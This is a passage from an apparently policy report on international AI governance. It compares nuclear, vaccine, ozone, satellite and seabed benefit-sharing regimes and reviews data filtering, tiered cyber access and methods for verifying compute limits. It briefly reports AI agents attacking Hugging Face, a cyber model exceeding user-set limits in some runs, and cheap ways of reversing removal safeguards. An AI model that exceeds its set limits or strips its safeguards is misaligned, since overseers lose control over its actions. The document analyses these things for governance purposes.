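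Even so, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive, since far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because nuclear weapons are expensive and some countries that could build them rely on a nuclear-armed ally instead.

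### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian heads of government, who were the first leaders to call for international control, declared that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that a determined aggressor would not build atomic weapons. Civilian programmes train the people, and sometimes supply the material, that a weapons programme needs.

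India is the standard example of a country turning civilian nuclear help to military use. It never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The case shows that such diversion is possible, but not how often it happens or whether India would have built a device without Canada's help, perhaps some years later.

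*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* concludes that Eisenhower's programme accelerated proliferation in some cases. Law and Ho point to two studies of whether peaceful nuclear assistance contributes to proliferation more generally. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements between governments, and Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examines the IAEA's technical assistance. The worry, as both titles suggest, is that such help makes a weapons programme more tempting or easier.

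Any statistical test of this idea has to deal with the fact that donors do not choose recipients at random. A hypothetical example shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Suppose 40 countries face a dangerous neighbour and 20% of them seek nuclear weapons, while 100 countries are safe and only 2% do. Help makes no difference to anyone's decision. Donors, who want allies in dangerous regions, help 30 of the threatened countries and 50 of the safe ones:

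| | Threatened | Safe | Seek weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 30 | 50 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 8.75% |
| Received no help | 10 | 50 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5% |

The countries that received help are 1.75 times as likely to seek weapons, although the help had no effect. Comparing threatened countries only with other threatened countries would remove this false result, but researchers can make such comparisons only for differences that somebody has measured. They cannot do so for secret intentions, such as when a government asks for a reactor because it already wants a bomb.

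Donors may also refuse to help countries they suspect of seeking weapons, which would make help look safer than it is. Help may even prevent some weapons programmes, since it brings inspectors into a country and gives the government benefits it could lose. A single count of "nuclear assistance" may also combine radioactive tracers for hospitals with training in producing bomb material.

### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

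The nuclear comparison is weakest where safeguards depend on measuring material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI system consists of data, algorithms and computing power, of which Peace Research Center Prague considers computing power the most tangible. Researchers who want to adapt safeguards to AI therefore concentrate on chips. Like bomb material, chips come from few suppliers, but they are not radioactive and are harder to detect. AI also has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* instead suggests using agreed capabilities as triggers, with development continuing until tests show that a model has one of them. This approach depends mostly on the tests, which are much less reliable than weighing uranium.

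Biological weapons may offer a better, though discouraging, comparison on this point. A pathogen can multiply, and laboratories use much of the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret programme of more than 50,000 people until 1991, and that the outside world learned of its size from defectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification plan, arguing that a cheat could still hide a great deal and that inspections might expose companies' secrets.

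Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. This difference makes the nuclear bargain harder to copy, but not impossible. Under the NPT, each state is responsible for all peaceful nuclear activity under its jurisdiction. An AI treaty could work the same way if governments first gave themselves the necessary powers over companies. The chemical weapons treaty already covers a largely private industry. Its members must admit inspectors at 12 hours' notice if another member demands it, unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop the inspection. AI companies would probably resist such inspections as strongly as any government, because they have trade secrets to protect.

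The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. The NPT came 23 years after the first bomb, and its members review it every five years, with the next review due in 2031. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow at least 380-fold between reviews. The trend may well not last that long, but even a much slower one would be too fast for a treaty whose amendments need the consent of every nuclear-weapon state. Wasil and colleagues find that much slower technical change, such as the development of hypersonic missiles, strained older agreements.

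Copying affects the benefits in the bargain more than the limits. A reactor stays where it is built and needs fuel, so its supplier keeps some influence for decades. Baruch wanted the Authority to lease certain materials for the same reason. An AI service that runs on the supplier's computers resembles leased fuel. A downloaded model is more like a published blueprint, except that it can also do the work itself. Hatz's review notes that releasing such a model has no direct nuclear parallel.

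The politics depend most on who already holds the technology. The NPT limited the recognised nuclear powers to the few countries that had tested a bomb by a set date, and many others accepted this partly because those powers promised to disarm. A similar limit on AI would now favour the United States and China, and it would require Europe, India and the Gulf states to stay permanently behind in a technology on which their economies may come to depend. Countries could give up the bomb without losing hospitals or factories. For this reason Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues for other models, such as the staged approval of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration. That approach might work well inside one country, but it doesn't settle what rival governments owe each other.

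Washington and Moscow also had a shared fear to build on. Both had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and by 1968 each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what stability would mean and what they gain by restraint. The agent attacks of 2026 have frightened officials in both capitals, but none has yet killed enough people to settle the argument.

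## Benefit-sharing rules for vaccines, ozone, satellites and the seabed

The nuclear treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology without naming a sum. Governments have written more precise benefit-sharing rules for flu vaccines, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, communications satellites and minerals on the ocean floor. The results range from a near-total phase-out of the ozone-destroying chemicals to a seabed fund that has nothing to distribute.

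### Flu viruses in return for vaccines

Countries used to send flu viruses to a laboratory network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and drug companies could use them free of charge. In late 2006 Indonesia, which avian flu had hit hard, stopped sending samples of the H5N1 virus. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler (2008) traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the products companies made from them.

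Indonesia's legal case was plausible. No treaty governed the network, and the Convention on Biological Diversity gives states control over their own biological resources. Fidler replies that the convention protects resources a country has cultivated or conserved, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to be rid of it. The United States argued that withholding samples would violate the new International Health Regulations, but these require states to share "public health information" and do not expressly mention samples.

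Indonesia's refusal to share its H5N1 viruses worked because other countries needed them at once. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered six countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and storing vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. In May WHO's members agreed to work out fairer terms. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. For months, however, the refusal left the world knowing less about a virus that might have started a pandemic.

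The new terms came in 2011 as the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A company that receives a potential pandemic flu virus from the network must sign a contract. Under WHO's original model contract, makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it;
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
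- donate antiviral drugs;
- reserve antiviral drugs at affordable prices;
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it without royalties.

WHO can negotiate vaccine shares of 5% to 20%. Suppose a company has promised to donate 10%. If it makes 50 million doses in the first month, it owes 5 million that month, and if output doubles in the second month, it owes 10 million. A promise of a fixed number of doses would not grow with output, and if it set no delivery date, the company could serve richer customers first.

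The timing matters because, twelve months after COVID-19 vaccines became available, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, according to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026). The paper reports that WHO has signed 17 contracts with flu vaccine makers, which give it access to about 11% of expected world output. In the best case this would be 940 million doses in the first year, or about one for every nine people in the world. Companies have also paid more than $350 million towards preparedness in 86 countries. All three authors work for WHO, which runs the framework, but they acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the contracts bind companies, and a government could still stop a company from delivering by banning vaccine exports.

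WHO checks compliance by tracking virus shipments in a public online system. Each shipment comes with a notice to sign a contract, and WHO reviews manufacturers' contracts at least every four years, according to its *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. But *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that the definition of the materials that trigger a contract leaves out genetic sequence data. A company that can work from a published sequence may never need a shipment. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem for conditional access.

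In *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023) argue that exchanging samples for benefits encourages countries to hold back samples in the hope of a better private deal. They would rather have governments share pathogens openly and secure poor countries' access to medicines separately. They also call praise for the framework premature, because no flu pandemic has tested it. Their alternative would remove the incentive to withhold samples, but also the leverage that got richer countries to negotiate in 2007.

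### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it donated, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. The members left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

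Negotiators trying to finalise the WHO pandemic agreement missed their first deadline, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators saw significant progress. Three more rounds are due before the new deadline of May 2027.

The main dispute is over contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that groups of developing countries want standard, binding contracts with manufacturers. African governments want regional centres to control the data, and want companies to sign contracts before seeing it. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator criticises the "transactional approach". Indonesia, now speaking for an alliance of developing countries, replied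 that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to. Developed countries also want anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would make it hard for WHO to tell which companies owe anything.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes that governments demand benefits when a company applies to sell a pandemic product, so nobody would have to prove which sample or sequence it had used. A company can often find a virus elsewhere, but it needs a regulator's permission to sell a vaccine. The weakness is that governments with large markets would have to impose the condition mainly for other countries' benefit. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

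### Ozone: more time, money and a trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before making the original cuts. Under the revised schedule, they froze their use in 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and ended it by 2010, with a few exemptions.

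Extra time was not enough for China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerators. Both joined only after the members had agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway, so the extra cost is $2 million. If the new process also saves $300,000 in running costs over the period the fund considers, the grant falls to $1.7 million.

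Rich members contribute according to the United Nations' scale for its own budget, and agree on a new total every three years. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote passes only with a majority in both groups. The budget grew from $240 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, and by late 2019 members had paid in more than $4 billion.

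Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the protocol controls, compared with 1990 levels. If countries keep their present policies, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The fund deserves only part of the credit, because rich countries made large cuts at their own expense.

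The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals. A non-member that proved it was meeting the limits could escape the ban, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its refusal to sign. Every country in the United Nations has now joined.

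The Montreal Protocol's compliance rules offer help first to countries that fall short. Governments report their own figures, and a ten-member committee looks into shortfalls. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC use, other members supported funding for its phase-out but limited its exports of the chemicals. A developing country that cannot meet its limits because donors have failed to provide money or technology can notify the other members, who may not start non-compliance proceedings until they have considered its case. Most of the AI proposals lack this protection. This approach suits a pollutant that does its damage over decades better than it would suit a dangerous AI capability.

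Scientists can also catch cheating from air samples, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese officials took action. This method would not work for AI rules because air samples cannot reveal a secret training run.

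The protocol also had unusually favourable conditions. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined early, and neither was giving up a decisive weapon. Negotiators allowed the Soviet Union to finish CFC plants already in its five-year plan.

### Satellites: votes according to use

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, shared a working service among its members. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system only for rich countries. In 1964 the United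 States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

Members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if they were competitive on price and quality.

Votes also depended on use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1%, partly because long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii counted towards its total, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. For some of them, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together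 held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then overcome European opposition with their support.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system. Intelsat had achieved global coverage in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. It didn't need inspectors to keep its members loyal, because they had few alternatives for more than a decade.

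Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to make the same cuts in poor countries, which would otherwise have paid much more. But rich members lost interest once they had other suppliers and the Cold War was over, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Forethought, a research organisation, offers early Intelsat as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Weighted votes would let the United States keep primary control while giving its allies real influence, and interim terms would allow a quick start. The United States also used Intelsat to choose satellites that suited poor countries and the military better than AT&T's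 design did, and Forethought thinks an AI project could similarly favour safe applications. American allies would have more bargaining power than they had over Intelsat, because the chip industry depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat. It favours an international project that has a monopoly on AGI development and includes safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

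Intelsat is a poor precedent for an agreement between rivals. The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them, and the Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The United States could tolerate this because the Soviet Union lagged in satellite communications, most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, and Intersputnik stayed small. A Chinese AI project outside an American-led one would be a much more serious competitor. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but considers a small group of allies more feasible. Intelsat also didn't require its members to give up a dangerous capability, so it offers no evidence that sharing benefits can persuade countries to do so.

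### The seabed: shares in an industry that did not exist

The deep seabed holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave an International Seabed Authority the power to license mining there and share the proceeds, with particular attention to developing countries.

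Under the convention, a company applies for an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority chooses which half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant gets the other half, so it has no reason to make either half worse. Under one of the original payment options, the company also owed 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. A mine producing metals worth $400 million a year would have paid $20 million a year at first and $48 million a year later.

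Mining companies also had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. The Reagan administration objected to this requirement, to limits on production, to the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council, and to a procedure that could change the rules without the Senate's consent. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign.

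A 1994 agreement rewrote the mining rules to bring industrial countries in. It cancelled the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, and ended members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also replaced the fixed charges with a promise of payments similar to those for mining on land, and reserved a council seat for the largest economy. Developing countries thus gave up much of what they had won in 1982. Britain and Germany joined, but the United States, whose objections had mattered most, stayed out because its Senate never approved the convention.

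The Authority can suspend or cancel a contract for serious breaches, but it has no such power over companies that work under American law alone. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American statute, including for international waters, and a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon applied. China, a member of the Authority with more exploration contracts than any other country, objected that this would break international law. At that point nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so after more than 40 years there were no mining proceeds to share. Nauru and Tonga had sponsored exploration at sites reserved for developing countries, but both contractors were subsidiaries of The Metals Company.

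### Comparing the four

The four arrangements differ on conditions that would also matter for AI:

| Arrangement | Clear exchange | Secure funding | Cost of staying out | Rival powers inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | Yes, for physical viruses; unclear for sequence data | Annual payments; vaccines only promised | Low for companies with another source | Yes in 2011; the US has since left WHO |
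| Montreal Protocol | Yes: phase-out for time and money | Yes, renewed every three years | High, because of the trade ban | Yes |
| Intelsat | Yes: capital and fees for service | Yes, from members and users | High until alternatives appeared | No |
| Seabed rules | Unclear value | No, without mining | Low for the US | Yes, except the US |

Only the Montreal Protocol meets all four conditions, and it has the strongest results. Its donors paid for specific changes in factories, and recipients could see both the money and the deadline. The seabed negotiators divided wealth that nobody had yet produced, as a plan to share future AI profits would. Their experience suggests that leading states will resist a duty to hand over technology more than a duty to pay, although the Reagan administration had other objections too.

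The table does not establish that these four conditions make an agreement succeed. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations, so four cases cannot separate their effects. The availability of CFC substitutes might explain the Montreal Protocol's success better than its fund or trade ban does. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought rivals together and lasted without any comparable funding for its promised benefits. The four cases are also famous and have well-documented rules, so they leave out agreements that collapsed early or that governments never managed to write. Their results are hard to compare because the influenza framework has not yet been tested in the kind of pandemic governments designed it for.

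## Whether dangers and benefits can be separated and compliance checked: technical evidence

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could name the chemicals they were banning, and scientists later detected a breach by sampling the air. For a similar agreement on dangerous AI capabilities to work, engineers would have to remove the dangerous abilities from a system, or keep them from most users, without ruining it for medicine or farming. Inspectors would also have to detect when someone secretly trained a system above the agreed limit. Recent experiments suggest that both are partly possible, though much more so for some dangers than for others.

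### Models that never learned the dangerous material

A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. But the knowledge stays in the model, so these safeguards are weak once anyone can download the weights. *Data filtering* removes hazardous documents from the collection before pretraining, so the model never learns what they contain.

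In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from papers on dangerous biology, about 8% of the main collection. In one version, they used a classifier to identify harmless documents among those removed and restore them for the last stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

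The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge but did no better than chance on one type of question about dangerous biology. They withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous text, more than ten times as many as existing safeguards withstand. The questions covered harmless facts that stand in for weapons knowledge, so the experiment did not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Filtering does not protect against hazardous information that reaches a model after training, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences.

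Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds, because someone with suitable data and skills could reverse such a safeguard for less than $100 in computing time, according to calculations in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own study, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, concerns models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use such models to design medicines, and developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. In the largest model, filtering made predictions about mutations in viral proteins clearly worse and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. But reversing the effect cost less than $80. The cost rose with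 the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones.

Filtering can be very precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models while trying to preserve the rest of biology. They kept the models from learning individual medical words and passages, rather than dropping whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model trained with word-level filtering scored around chance on two medical exams and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but their result also shows that a supplier could remove knowledge recipients need.

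A supplier that wanted five versions of a model, each with different abilities, would normally have to train five models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead add small removable modules to a single model and train each module mainly on one subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering that subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five. A donor could use this method to give a vaccine laboratory the virology module and leave it out for everyone else. However, the researchers tested the method only against an attacker with little data, and they expect that an attacker with more could recover some of the removed knowledge.

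All of these models are small. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the largest of them. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues each found that removal works better as models grow. This is encouraging, but these experiments don't show that removal would work on a frontier model.

### Refusals and vetted users

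A company that runs a model on its own computers has more options, since it can screen every request and answer, block the dangerous ones, and close the account of a user who keeps trying. Screening errs in both directions. Rathi and Radford note that attackers still get past such defences, while Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems have met high refusal rates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes building safeguards that are both strong and precise enough for cybersecurity as a major challenge.

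Laboratories have responded by giving users different levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but professionals who apply and are approved face fewer restrictions. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user is authorised to test. Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations that test such things as power grids and flight systems.

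Anthropic tested the scheme on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

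The 34 successes amount to 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards. On these tasks, then, the vetting and monitoring of Red Team users were the only protection left. All 50 attempts without approval failed, which is a good result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and a real attacker could try far more often. Anthropic also tested its own product, and the test did not measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

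OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents it as a way to equip defenders before attackers catch up. Users must prove their identity, sign a binding agreement, use a physical security key and accept continuous monitoring, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. If the subsidies extended to foreign governments, they would share benefits on a scale that few of the treaty proposals specify.

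Vetting works best where the supplier can check who the user is and a court can punish a lie, and both are hardest between rival countries. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier. A Chinese power company needs to find its own weaknesses as much as an American one does, but the US government would probably reject its application.

### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

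Most of what recipients want from AI has little to do with dangerous biology. A model can read chest X-rays, recognise crop diseases and teach mathematics without any information on how scientists modify viruses. A donor could filter that information out and keep most of the benefits a poor country would ask for.

Dangers and benefits are much harder to separate within virology because, as Roland and colleagues point out, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A country that wanted to develop its own flu vaccines would lose a great deal if it had only a filtered model. It would probably need hosted access for a few named scientists, which brings back the problem of vetting.

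In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers do much of the same work, such as looking for flaws and testing whether someone could exploit them. Often the only difference is whether the system's owner has agreed, and the software a model examines doesn't show that. Removing a model's ability to find and test flaws would therefore also remove most of the benefit, so suppliers have to distinguish between users instead.

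Developers can also train a model to respect the limits a user sets, an aim described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. International Business Times reports that, without the safety instructions used in deployment, the model exceeded those limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, 100,000 runs would still produce about 70 breaches. Such training could prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not help if the user lied about having permission.

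A donor can avoid part of the problem by sharing software repairs but not the model. According to Help Net Security, partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to the people who maintain widely used software. Everyone who installs a repaired program benefits, including people in a rival country, and nobody gets a new means of attack from the donor's model. However, the companies supplied these figures, and finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it.

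### What a donor can monitor and take back

What a donor shares largely determines whether it can enforce conditions on the recipient:

| Benefit | Can the donor monitor its use? | Can the donor withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, if it keeps records | Yes, at once |
| Open weights | No | No |
| Chips | Only with inspections or special hardware | Rarely, without a remote switch |
| Skills | Hardly | No, but it can stop further training |

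Monitoring a hosted service requires keeping records, which recipients may not accept. Anthropic's programme generally requires the company to retain users' data so it can look for misuse. A foreign ministry would be reluctant to leave a list of its security flaws with an American company. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, while maintaining safeguards against misuse. A benefit-sharing scheme could do the same, provided inspectors could still see the records when they needed to.

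Withdrawing a model works, but can affect far more people than intended. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that a US government order against Anthropic in June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, but the company took two models offline to comply.

The threat of withdrawal is also weaker once a comparable model is free to download. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, citing measurements from 2024, put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues warned that open models could spread frontier abilities within a few months of their release, but did not measure the gap. An overall figure can mislead, because the gap may differ between fields such as biology and hacking.

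If the older measurement still holds, withholding a model delays access to equivalent capabilities by less than a year. In the hypothetical case of State N, the universities could probably have downloaded an equally good model by the end of the original twelve-month suspension. A delay of six to twelve months can still matter. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the leading closed models could handle tasks about two to eight times as long as open ones can. Defenders can also use that time to repair their systems. But a treaty that relied only on withholding access would have to give states a new reason to comply every year, unless it also covered what companies may release with open weights.

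### Checking a limit on large training runs

Most treaty proposals define their limit by the number of computing operations used in training, because computing power leaves physical traces. How many places inspectors would have to watch depends on where governments set the limit. The cost estimates by Maiwald and colleagues imply that an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run would take:

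| Number of chips | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 days | 9.6 years |
| 3,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 35,000 | 1 day | 100 days |

Chips newer than the H100 would be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, equates 1,000 H100s with a data centre that uses about one megawatt, and estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such centres. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would let inspectors concentrate on much larger sites, but the 10²⁴ limit in the MAGIC proposal and Miotti's draft treaty would require them to track very many ordinary data centres.

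The survey describes proposals for **chip counts**, in which owners would register their AI chips and where they keep them, and update the register after every sale. It also describes a register of data centres, including those that have no AI chips but could be converted to use them. It rates both registers as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could then compare the chip register with manufacturers' sales, much as nuclear inspectors compare accounts with measurements. If manufacturers had sold 100,000 chips and owners had registered 97,000, the missing 3,000 could break the lower limit in 12 days but would need more than three years to break the higher one. The drawback is that each rival learns how much computing power the other has and where it is.

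**Data-centre inspection** can confirm that registered chips are where their owners say they are, but it is harder to show what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors continuously monitor chip use at declared sites, with cameras designed to resist tampering. Continuous access could also let inspectors learn a lot about a site's layout, security and customers.

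**Energy use** is easier to monitor. A power meter shows whether thousands of chips are running and for how long, and the draft agreement adds measurements of heat and network traffic. These readings could reveal that a supposedly idle site was busy. They would be weaker evidence that it was training a forbidden model, because serving millions of users also takes a lot of power. They show when a rival is working and at what scale, but little about the content of that work.

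**Hardware records** could provide a direct check on compliance. The survey describes devices on or beside AI chips that would check whether the chips had followed agreed rules without disclosing the rest of their work. Manufacturers could add them to new chips, or inspectors could fit them to old ones. If they worked, they would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy more than any other method. But each government would worry that the other had hidden spying tools in the devices. The draft agreement also includes a means of disabling chips remotely, which few armies would accept if foreigners could use it.

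**Staff interviews** need no new technology. An engineer can tell an inspector about a secret project, its purpose and who ordered it, which is information a meter cannot provide. Interviews might also expose trade secrets, and they are of little use without whistleblower protection like that in Miotti's draft treaty.

**Intelligence** is the main defence against sites that nobody has declared, as the secret Soviet and Iranian weapons programmes showed. Satellites could help find very large data centres, but small ones look like many other buildings. Governments already use these methods, and can do so without the other side's consent. Wasil and colleagues note that under the START treaties Washington and Moscow agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring, a promise that would be easy to copy in an AI agreement. But a government that accuses a rival of cheating may have to reveal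 how it found out.

Chip registers are therefore close to ready, but there is not yet a reliable way to prove what the chips have computed. As a fallback, the draft agreement requires owners to switch off their chips if current methods can't give inspectors enough assurance, and inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. That rule would be safe but extremely disruptive, since the same chips might be running a hospital service. It also gives owners a strong reason to accept better monitoring.

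Even a perfectly verified limit on training would miss some dangers. The largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a hundredth of the stricter limit, although such models are directly relevant to pathogens. A training limit also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were already trained. Governments would need other controls for these dangers, such as the restrictions on access to specialised biological data that Maiwald and colleagues suggest.

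### Safety research that rivals could share

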